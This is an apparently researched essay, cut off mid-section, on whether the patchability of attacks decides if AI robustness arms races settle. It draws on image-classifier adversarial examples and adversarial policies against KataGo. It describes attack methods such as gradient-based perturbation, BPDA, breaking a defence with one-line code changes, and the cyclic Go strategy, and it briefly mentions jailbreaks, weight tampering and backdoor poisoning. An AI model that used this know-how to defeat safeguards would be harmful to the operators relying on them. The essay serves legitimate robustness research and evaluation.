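# Does the patchability of single attacks decide whether a robustness arms race converges?

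## Patches, repeated attacks and what counts as convergence

In a robustness arms race, attackers find a way to make an AI system misbehave, defenders block it, and attackers look for another way. The term comes from computer security. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, where neither side can mount a perfect attack or defence and each can answer the other's last move by committing more resources. Some of these contests have gone through many rounds of claimed fixes and new breaks, while in others researchers agreed early on whether the defences worked. Patchability, meaning how easily and quickly a defender can stop a discovered attack in the systems people use, may explain this difference.

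If a user finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse, the company can add a filter for every user the same afternoon, because it runs the chatbot on its own servers. A photographer who uses a tool to alter a picture slightly, so that AI models cannot learn from it, has less control after posting the result online. If someone works out how to strip the protection months later, the photographer can protect the next picture differently but cannot change the copies that strangers have already saved. The makers of Glaze, a tool that protects artists' work in this way, say that version 2.1 is stronger than earlier versions, but copies downloaded before the upgrade still have the older protection.

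### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a photo of a cat with faint added noise that a classifier labels as a dog. Researchers usually require that some distance D(x, x′) between the original image x and the altered image x′ be at most a small number ε. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical limit of 8 steps per pixel on a 255-step scale. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term more broadly, for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, because what matters for security is that an adversary supplied it.

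A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a language model's safeguards. The attacker controls only the input text but can write anything, so no limit like ε bounds the search. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for a wide range of forbidden requests.

Weight tampering means changing a model's parameters, for example by further training, to remove its safeguards. Open-weight models are the most exposed because anyone can download and modify their parameters. Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker who can tamper with weights is strictly more powerful than one who can only edit inputs, because the tamperer can also edit inputs.

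Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters training data so that models trained on it behave as the attacker wants. One common aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a small square of white pixels that makes a classifier return the attacker's chosen label. With image-protection tools, the defender is the one who alters the data, and the attacker is whoever strips the alteration out.

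### Attack instances and attack methods

An attack instance is one specific harmful input, file or edit, such as a prompt or an altered image. An attack method is a procedure that produces new attack instances on demand. A patch is a change a defender makes to stop an attack that someone has already found.

Defenders often learn of a single instance of an attack first, and a filter for one string of text may be enough to stop it. If the attacker found that string by rewording a refused request until the chatbot complied, the filter does not prevent further rewording, and the attacker may need only minutes to find another string. Williams-King and colleagues argue that most jailbreak patches, like this filter, target one mechanism and leave many similar routes open. The same thing happens in academic work. Carlini (2024), a security researcher, describes a patch to one published defence that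 failed after a one-line change to the attack code, and a further fix that also failed.

Some theory supports the worry that attackers will not run out of instances. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, then some prompt exists that triggers it. But the result gives no estimate of how long an attacker would have to search for that prompt, which decides whether patching is worth the trouble.

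### Five measurable parts of patchability

The cost of a patch is what the defender spends on it in labour, computing and money. A new filter rule may take an engineer a few hours, but retraining a large model can cost far more. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) reports that OpenAI did not fix a known bug in its language model GPT-3 because the company did not think the fix was worth an estimated $4.6 million of retraining.

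Delay is the time between the discovery of an attack and when a patch takes effect. It can be long even when the defender controls every copy of the model. Williams-King and colleagues report that one short phrase could override developers' instructions in OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024.

The breadth of a patch is the number of attacks it stops besides the one reported. A filter for one string has a breadth close to zero. Retraining on a whole family of attacks might stop thousands of prompts that nobody has written yet, or only those that resemble the training examples. A tester can find out which by attacking the patched system with methods that weren't used to make the patch. Breadth can even be negative. Lohn and Hoffman describe early evidence that protecting against one technique can increase vulnerability to another, so a defence that makes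 it harder to hide a tank in an image may make it easier to trick the system into detecting a tank where there is none.

A patch's reach is the share of copies in use that receive it. For a chatbot on a company's servers, this is nearly all of them. For an open-weight model, it depends on each person who holds a copy, and people who want the safeguards gone have good reason to keep the old file. Lohn and Hoffman add an intermediate case of systems that adapt to each user, such as the face recognition that unlocks a phone. Because the copies differ slightly, a patch that works on one may not work on another.

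The last part is harm to legitimate use, the share of permitted uses that the patch spoils by refusing harmless requests or lowering accuracy. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to make image classifiers resist altered inputs. The winning entry lowered accuracy from 79 to 62 percent, and the alterations still worked more than half the time. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on the threat. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that any loss of ordinary accuracy may be too much where real attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm.

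Adding these up into one score would be a mistake. A hosted chatbot does well on cost, delay and reach but may do badly on breadth. That combination could keep an arms race going, because the defender can stop every reported attack and still leave attackers almost as many others to find.

### Adaptive attacks and the last move

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Whether an attack is a fair test depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Carlini and colleagues hold that a threat model should always assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

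Gilmer and colleagues explain the value of this knowledge through the order of play. If the attacker goes first, it must commit to a procedure for making bad inputs. A procedure that ignores the defender's model produces inputs with a fixed statistical pattern, so the defender can collect samples, train on them and do better against the rest. If the defender goes first, the attacker can study the finished model and compute inputs against its actual parameters, which leaves no fixed pattern to learn. *SoK* (2024), a survey of research on adversarial examples, calls this order and whether the game repeats key to a practical understanding of the problem.

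The operator of a hosted chatbot can patch it after each attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call a reactive defence. Someone who has released a model's weights or published a photo cannot change the copies other people hold, so they needed a proactive defence, one that anticipated every later attack. Attackers can respond to each patch, but a patch can stop a particular attack on a hosted system the day after its discovery, whereas an attack on a released file works for as long as people keep the file.

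Testing a defence only against old attacks also makes the attacker move first, although a real attacker can adapt to the defence. This can create false security, which is confidence based on tests weaker than the attacks the defence will face. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 language-model defences. Most of these defences had attack success rates (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 percent for most of the 12.

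More ordinary testing does not fix this. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works. Without a proof, the only evidence is that people who tried hard to break the system failed. In their example, a system fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

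### Three outcomes and two predictions

Convergence means that the contest settles, either because new attacks become too costly or because someone shows that the defence does not work.

An arms race settles most firmly on security when a defence is certified, meaning that a mathematical proof shows no attack within a stated limit can succeed. Without a proof, the evidence is that capable, well-informed attackers keep failing even with more effort than real attackers would make. How much effort is enough is open to dispute. Nasr and colleagues would not credit a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can overcome in 24 hours. Vassilev and colleagues see value in anything that raises the effort required above what would-be attackers are willing to make. These positions are compatible if the attackers differ, since a state agency will persist longer than a casual user.

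A contest can also settle on known failure. Researchers then agree that the defence does not hold within its own threat model, and the people who relied on it stop doing so or at least know the risk. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack outside that threat model does not break the defence. If a defence is claimed only to resist changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses a different kind of change may be important research, but it does not refute that claim.

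In the remaining outcome, the contest does not settle, and defenders keep claiming robustness while attackers keep breaking their defences. A defence that nobody has seriously attacked also belongs in this category, because years without a break may only reflect a lack of attempts.

The patchability hypothesis makes two predictions about which outcome to expect:

1. Patchable settings produce repeated false security. A defence reports success, a break follows, a patch restores the good test results, and confidence returns until the next break.
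2. Unpatchable settings produce earlier and clearer verdicts. The first working attack keeps working, and the defender has no newer version to point to.

In an unpatchable setting, the clear verdict will probably be that the defence fails in most cases, though a proof or a long run of failed attacks could settle the question in the defence's favour. Dated records can test both predictions if they show when a defence first appeared, when an adaptive attack first broke it, how many rounds followed, and whether researchers still propose defences of the same kind. A patchable setting that settled quickly would count against the hypothesis, as would an unpatchable one with a long string of claimed fixes.

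Even if nobody can update the copies already in circulation, anyone can easily publish a new defence for the next release, so the cycle of claims and breaks can continue in the research literature. The second prediction therefore needs the extra assumption that researchers judge a defence by what attackers can do to it after release.

The same pattern has other possible explanations. Open-weight models differ from hosted chatbots in how far a patch reaches, but they also face a stronger attacker, which might be enough to produce an early verdict. Gilmer and colleagues blame a "cycle of falsification" in early work on adversarial examples partly on papers that did not state the rules of the game, which has nothing to do with patching. Rando and colleagues note that companies update their hosted models without announcement, so outsiders often cannot reproduce a result or compare two defences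 fairly. That would also prolong a contest, and patching would be responsible, but by making progress hard to measure rather than by directly creating false confidence.

### A small model of repeated search

A short calculation shows how the same patch can matter a great deal in one system and hardly at all in another. Suppose a system has n flaws, any of which would let an attack through, and an hour of search finds any given live flaw with probability p = 1/1000. Flaws then turn up at a rate of about n × p per hour, and the average wait for the next one is

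T = 1 / (n × p) hours.

With 20 flaws, a search takes about 50 hours. If the defender patches 15 of them, leaving five, it takes 200 hours. With 10,000 flaws, a search takes six minutes, and patching 15 lengthens it by about half a second.

| Flaws at the start | Flaws each patch removes | Wait before patching | Wait after 15 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50 hours | 200 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 hours | 0.1 hours |
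| 10,000 | 500 | 0.1 hours | 0.4 hours |

A defender removing one flaw at a time would have to remove 9,995 to reach a 200-hour wait in the larger system. Lohn and Hoffman quote the British government, which reasons similarly that there is "no security benefit in fixing a single vulnerability" in ordinary software that is vulnerable by design.

The bottom row of the table shows the effect of breadth. If each patch removes 500 flaws, 15 patches leave 2,500, and the wait rises fourfold, as it does in the system with 20 flaws. The wait is still only 24 minutes, but five more patches of the same breadth would remove every flaw. Reach matters too, because an attacker who can choose among copies will search an unpatched one, where n has not changed.

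Patches also make the system less useful. If each one blocks 0.2 percent of legitimate requests, and the errors are independent, a system with 100 patches refuses about 18 percent of legitimate requests (1 − 0.998^100). Fifteen patches would block only about 3 percent, which a defender might well accept in exchange for making the attacker wait four times as long. At 9,995 patches, about two legitimate requests in a billion would get through.

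These results depend heavily on the assumption that all flaws are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that ten flaws are easy to find, each turning up on average once in ten hours of search, and that the other 9,990 each turn up once in a million hours. The average wait to find a flaw is then about one hour. Patching the ten easy flaws raises it to about 100 hours, even though 99.9 percent of the flaws remain. A large number of flaws therefore makes patching futile only if they are also easy to find.

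The model also assumes that no new flaws appear. In practice, a new feature, a new model version or the patch itself can introduce some, and if they arrive as fast as the defender removes old ones, the wait never grows. The search can also speed up. A new attack method that makes every flaw ten times easier to find cuts a 200-hour wait to 20 hours. Williams-King and colleagues make the more general point that a defender cannot stay ahead if new attacks take far fewer resources than new defences.

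The assumption of independent errors affects only the estimated harm to legitimate use. If all 100 patches block the same harmless requests, the share of harmless requests blocked stays at 0.2 percent, and if no two patches block the same request, it reaches 20 percent.

Nobody can directly count the flaws in a real system, but outsiders can observe how long attackers take to find each new break. The model implies that, for attackers of equal skill and effort, this time should grow if patching works. If the flaws are numerous and easy to find, it should stay about the same however many patches the defender applies.

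## Image classifiers: more than a decade of defences against adversarial examples

Two research groups independently reported adversarial examples in 2013. Biggio and colleagues fooled support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, as well as neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* that Szegedy's group also offered a first explanation, which was that each successive layer of a deep network can amplify a disturbance, so a change too faint to see in the image may be large by the time it reaches the output.

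In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini estimated that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years.

For most of that time, few businesses depended on image classifiers, as Carlini points out, so the defenders were mainly researchers who published a method and moved on. They had no product to patch or users to protect. If false security comes from patching, there should have been little of it in this literature.

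### Why blocking one image achieves so little

A defender can easily reject one altered photo, or add it to the training data with the correct label. But the attacker can still use the same method on other photos, just as an attacker can get around a filter that blocks one string of text.

When developers train a network, a program works out how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong. It then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can run the same calculation on the image instead, leaving the parameters alone and moving the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the usual version, projected gradient descent, which repeats one step many times:

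x_(i+1) = Proj( x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i, y)) )

Here x_i is the image after i steps and y is its correct label. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the loss. The sign function keeps that direction but discards the gradient's size, so every value moves by the same small amount α. Proj then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its original.

The attack usually begins at a random point near the original, so a second run ends at a different image. Each photo in CIFAR-10, the standard test set for this research, has 32 by 32 pixels and 3,072 colour values. If the attack can change each value by at most 8 steps in either direction, each value has up to 17 permitted settings, and one photo has up to about 10^3,780 permitted versions. A list of banned images could never cover a meaningful share of them.

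In his talk, Carlini contrasts neural networks with ordinary software, where people have to find the bugs in a compiled program one at a time. Gradient descent finds a neural network's bugs automatically, and an attacker can use it against any network that a developer can train with it. A useful patch therefore has to work against gradient descent itself.

### Hiding the gradient

Many early defenders tried to deprive attackers of the gradient. In defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in November 2015, the defender trains one network normally, then trains a second to reproduce its class probabilities, softened by a setting called the temperature. When the defender returns the temperature to normal, the second network's scores become so extreme that the gradient rounds to zero for most images. The group reported that the defence cut an existing attack's success rate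 on one network from about 95 percent to below 0.5 percent.

Eight months later, in July 2016, Carlini and David Wagner broke the defence by rescaling the scores before computing the gradient, which made the gradient usable again. Their next attacks, published that August, succeeded every time against both distilled and undefended networks. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost none of that year's defences came with an adaptive test.

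The largest single round came in 2018. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted 13 papers on defences, according to a slide deck by Athalye and colleagues. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine that offered no mathematical proof and claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left attackers without a useful gradient to follow. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one partially.

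They posted the results in February 2018, before the conference took place. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the conference that published the attacks came only three months after the one that published the defences.

A different technique defeated each way of hiding the gradient. Some defences cleaned up the image, for example by compressing it as a JPEG, and a gradient cannot pass through such a step. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real cleaning step but computed the gradient as if the step changed nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still points in a useful direction, because a cleaned image looks much like the original. They called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Other defences resized or padded the image at random, so that a gradient computed for one random draw was misleading for the next. Averaging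 the gradient over many draws solved this problem. The designers of one such defence had dismissed a stronger attack of this kind as computationally impossible.

| Defence | Accuracy under the original authors' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros), with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning the image by compression, cropping or patching | over 60% | 0% |
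| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (uses a generative model to make the image more typical) | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that anyone could check for. A many-step attack should do better than a single-step one, an attacker who can see inside the network should do better than one who can't, and an attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed. If any of these doesn't hold, the attack is probably stuck, and the defence's good result is weak evidence of its strength.

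### Adversarial training as a broad patch

The two defences that survived this round were both forms of adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' version, from 2017, trains the network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

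min over θ of E_(x,y)~D [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In this formula, f is the network with parameters θ, x + δ is the original image plus the attacker's change, and L is the loss when the correct label is y. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, here those that move no colour value by more than 8/255 of its range. The inner maximum is the highest loss that a permitted change to one image can cause. E averages this worst-case loss over images and labels from the data D, and the outer minimum means that the defender chooses θ to make the average as small as possible.

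No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it by running projected gradient descent on every training image, typically for ten steps. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. The approximation is also why the method comes without a guarantee. If the ten steps miss the most harmful change, the network trains against a milder one, and training minimises only a lower bound on the true worst case, as Brau and colleagues put it.

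The approach differs from adding one bad image to the training set because developers rerun the attack on each new version of the network, so it trains on new examples that target its current weaknesses. (They can similarly retrain a game-playing program against a known winning strategy.) Rerunning the attack makes the patch much broader, though mostly within the set S. Athalye and colleagues caution that training only on this kind of change gives limited protection against other kinds.

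Their attacks left Madry's network with 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with the figure in its original paper. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences of this kind, now lists it at 44 percent. That three-point drop is small compared with the losses of the other 2018 defences. The network is also less accurate on ordinary photos, at 87 percent compared with 95 percent for the undefended network on the same leaderboard.

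Adding another defence to adversarial training could make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept only 30 percent accuracy under attack, less than adversarial training alone. Its designers had trained the network against a weak attack that worked poorly on the encoding, so the network never learned to resist a strong one. Tramèr and colleagues later found the same problem in many other combined defences.

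### Better testing, same result

Researchers responded to the 2018 results by running adaptive tests more often. The share of new defences that included one had risen to a third in 2018, by Tramèr and colleagues' estimate, and to nearly all by early 2020. Tramèr's team then chose 13 defences from leading conferences and broke every one, reducing most of them to the accuracy of an undefended network. The team offered its code or adversarial examples to each defence's authors. One group did not reply, and the others all acknowledged that the attacks worked.

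The defences were again broken quickly. The attack paper appeared in February 2020. The oldest of the 13 defences dated from 2018, and five were from 2020. ME-Net, which randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image, went online in May 2019 and lasted about nine months.

These attacks needed no new techniques. Many of the teams behind these defences had tested them with an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence, without changing it. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the network's output change abruptly when the input changes slightly. Its designers intended this to disrupt the gradient, two years after Athalye and colleagues had shown that this strategy worked badly. Tramèr's team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences.

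Thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of the failure rate for all defences, because the team picked papers that illustrated different ideas and skipped those that seemed likely to fail in the same way as one already on the list. But they fixed the list in advance and reported every result, and each defence had already passed expert review.

### A common test and a plateau

Also in 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning. One of the four doesn't use gradients, which helps against defences that hide them. In a large comparison of published defences, AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the reported figure in almost every case. RobustBench applies it to every entry under the same perturbation limit, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in the main table. The organisers restrict entries to keep out designs that merely disable gradient-based attacks,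 and they accept results from outside attackers who lower an entry's accuracy further.

The table below gives the best accuracy under attack among all entries up to the end of each year, with each entry measured against the strongest known attack on it.

| Year | Best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 66.6% |
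| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |

The record rose by 22 points in the first two years and by 8 in the next four. Carlini's talk describes a similar chart. In 2020 the trend looked roughly linear, and extending it would have given about 90 percent by 2024. The record has not moved since 2024. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard in July 2026, none of them published after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place. On CIFAR-100, a harder test with 100 classes, the best entry is from 2023 and is 42.7 percent accurate under attack.

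The leaders got this far largely through scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photos. They fitted curves to the results of many smaller training runs to predict the effect of more data and computing, and the curves level off at about 90 percent. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024.

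The test may account for part of the remaining gap. In a small study, people classified only about 90 percent of the attacked images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the errors to the attack, which can stay within the limit and still change a small, blurry photo of a horse so much that it no longer looks like one. If they are right, 100 percent was never attainable, but the machines' 74 percent is still well below the human score.

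Robust networks also remain less accurate on unaltered photos. Bunzel compared each defended CIFAR-10 network with an undefended one of the same or similar design, and the defended ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate. They averaged 12 points below the best undefended classifier, though the most robust networks were about 6 points below it.

AutoAttack has not made adaptive attacks unnecessary. MeanSparse, a 2024 defence that adds a component to the leading network, has 75.3 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, which would be a record. An attack using BPDA cut that to 73.1 percent, slightly below the accuracy of the network without the component. Bunzel still gives the higher figure and calls MeanSparse the most robust entry. AutoAttack alone reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All to 18.5 percent, and additional attacks reduced it to 7.4 percent. These cases are exceptions,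 since only four of the 98 defended networks in the RobustBench table lost more than one percentage point of accuracy when someone tried something stronger than AutoAttack.

### Four versions of Sabre

Researchers can still publish defences without submitting them to a leaderboard. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer-security conferences, accepted a paper by Diallo and Patras on Sabre, a defence that filters an image before classifying it. They reported that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29 to 11 percent.

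Some of the figures in their paper could not have been correct. They reported high accuracy on handwritten digits even when the attacker could change each pixel by half its full range. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier can then do better than a one-in-ten guess. They also reported higher accuracy under some attacks than with no attack. They explained that Sabre removes noise, including noise already present in ordinary images. Carlini answered that in that case leaving the image alone would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

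Carlini (2024) reports in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that the defence's test code wrapped the filter in BPDA, which replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, and accuracy fell to zero. A revised version of the defence added a rounding step that the original paper had not mentioned. The step had a gradient, but it pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. Carlini wrapped the step in BPDA, again by changing one line, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.

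Carlini published both breaks on 6 May 2024. A third version, with about 300 lines of changes, came out between 24 and 27 May, and Carlini broke it on 27 May by switching off one line during the attack. A fourth version followed on 4 June. Following the gradient in this version raised accuracy to 100 percent, so Carlini added a minus sign to reverse the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 4 percent.

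Three patches to Sabre within a few months took little time or effort, but each stopped only the exact attack code that Carlini had just used and failed against a version that differed by one line. The authors replied that they had considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre to be outside the scope of their paper. They had run AutoAttack, but a standard attack gives misleading results if the code around it supplies a bad gradient.

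### Proofs that no later attack can overturn

Certified defences offer a way out of this cycle, and the best-known method is randomized smoothing. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, run an ordinary classifier on each copy, and return the class it picks most often.

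Suppose the classifier picks the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no change to the image smaller than R can alter the answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With noise of 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.9 and a runner-up probability of 0.1,

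R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof works because a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies around it only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, where the classifier's votes are already known. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier would lose votes for the top class fastest as the cloud moves. With two classes, after a shift of length d, this worst classifier still picks the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ converts a position back into a probability. In the example, this probability falls to one half at d = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, so the top class keeps its majority for any shorter shift. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's internal structure, so it works for networks of any size.

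The radius measures the total change to the image, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 163 steps to a single value or 5 steps to each of 1,000 values. The leaderboard's attackers may make changes outside this radius, so certified and leaderboard accuracies are not directly comparable. For example, moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photo by 8 steps gives a total change of 1.74. Certifying a radius that large at the same noise level would require the top class to win more than 99.97 percent of the votes.

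On ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of test images as correctly classified and safe within a radius of 0.5. The figure fell to 37 percent at a radius of 1 and 12 percent at a radius of 3. More noise extends the radius but hides more of the picture, so accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67 to 44 percent across the same settings.

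The proof also depends on p_A, which the defender can only estimate by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images this way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

Another family of methods avoids the sampling by limiting how much the network can amplify any change. If its outputs never change by more than L times the change in the image, the safe radius, measured as before, is at least the top score's lead over the next, divided by L√2. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.9, that again gives about 0.64, but with certainty and from a single run of the network. Brau and colleagues add that such a certificate covers only the stability of the answer. A network that is confidently wrong about an image can have a certificate for its wrong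 answer.

Certified accuracy has kept improving while the leaderboard has stalled. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8 to 92.0 percent. Earlier networks with limited amplification gained little from being made larger, and most had no more than 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this type of network to between one and two billion parameters, and the gains had not levelled off. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 was up to 8 points higher than that of earlier networks of this type.

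A proof can limit how far better attacks could lower a network's accuracy. One older network on RobustBench has been proven to classify at least 32.2 percent of CIFAR-10 test photos correctly under any attack within the 8/255 limit. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.6 percent, so a better attack could lower it by at most 0.4 points. But the network gets only 45 percent of unaltered photos right, so hardly anyone would want to use it.

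### Weak tests and missing patches

The history has the pattern that the patchability hypothesis predicts for patchable systems, with repeated reports of success and repeated breaks, but it mostly lacks the patching. Nobody repaired defensive distillation and sent the repair to users, and the nine defences from 2018 were separate ideas from separate groups. Sabre is the clear exception, though its fixes went to a code repository on which no product depended. A steady stream of new papers can evidently sustain a false sense of security without any deployed system to patch.

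Weak testing explains more of it. Researchers tested their own defences, had reason to want a good result, and could stop at the first attack that failed. Telling them to use adaptive attacks was not enough, as the 13 defences of 2020 showed. Verdicts became much more stable once someone else ran a strong attack under a fixed limit. It is hard to say how much of that stability comes from the test itself, because RobustBench excludes some of the designs whose robustness AutoAttack is most likely to overestimate, and most of its entries use adversarial training, which was already holding up well under attack before the leaderboard existed.

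The second prediction, that unpatchable settings bring early and clear verdicts, fits individual defences better than the field. Once authors have published a defence and its code, attackers can study a fixed target, and they broke distillation, the 2018 defences and ME-Net within about nine months. But those attackers also had full access to the network and a quick method that applied to almost any design. Carlini says in the 2024 talk that two days are enough to tell whether a defence for image classifiers works, and doubts that anyone can do the same for language models. With such a good test, verdicts might have come just as fast even if defenders had been able to patch.

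The field took seven years from the discovery of adversarial examples to agree on a common test, and defences since then have been partly robust. The best network correctly classifies about 74 percent of CIFAR-10 photos under attack. An attacker who needs only one mistake and can try ten photos, each with an independent 26 percent chance of being misclassified, would succeed about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.74^10).

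## The Go program KataGo: retraining against a known winning strategy

Few researchers who defended image classifiers repaired the same system twice, but the Go program KataGo has a longer history of repairs. Its creator, David Wu, retrained it against a winning strategy that researchers had found, and the same researchers then attacked the retrained versions.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. The game also avoids some of the disputes that complicate other tests of robustness, because the attacker can make only legal moves and an attack succeeds if it wins the game. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) add that Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness, since every opponent is trying to win.

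KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. Visits measure the amount of search and are roughly the number of positions examined per move. KataGo is stronger than any human at about 128 visits or more.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that an attacker develops to make a particular opponent play badly, even if it doesn't work against anyone else. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such policies against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first posted in November 2022. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters or compute gradients through it, so they had less access than most attackers of image classifiers.

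The adversary started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version, or to the same version with more search, whenever it was winning often enough.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points, since a game of Go ends when both players pass. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after training equivalent to only 20 days on one V100 graphics processor. Wang's team patched this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But the patch created a new weakness, because in some positions whoever moves next loses stones and should pass instead. Another adversary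 learned to set up these positions against the patched program, a trick that failed against the unpatched one.

The team then ran the same training against the patched version, which produced the cyclic adversary. This took 2,223 GPU-days, which the team estimated was about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The new adversary won every game against KataGo without search and 97 percent at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo only slowly. The adversary still won 82 percent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 percent of 50 at ten million, where KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

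The adversary plays at about a novice's level, and amateurs beat it easily. People can also copy its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

### How a ring of stones misleads KataGo

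A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, which are called the group's liberties. In the cyclic strategy, the adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. A human player would notice the danger and capture the small inner group first.

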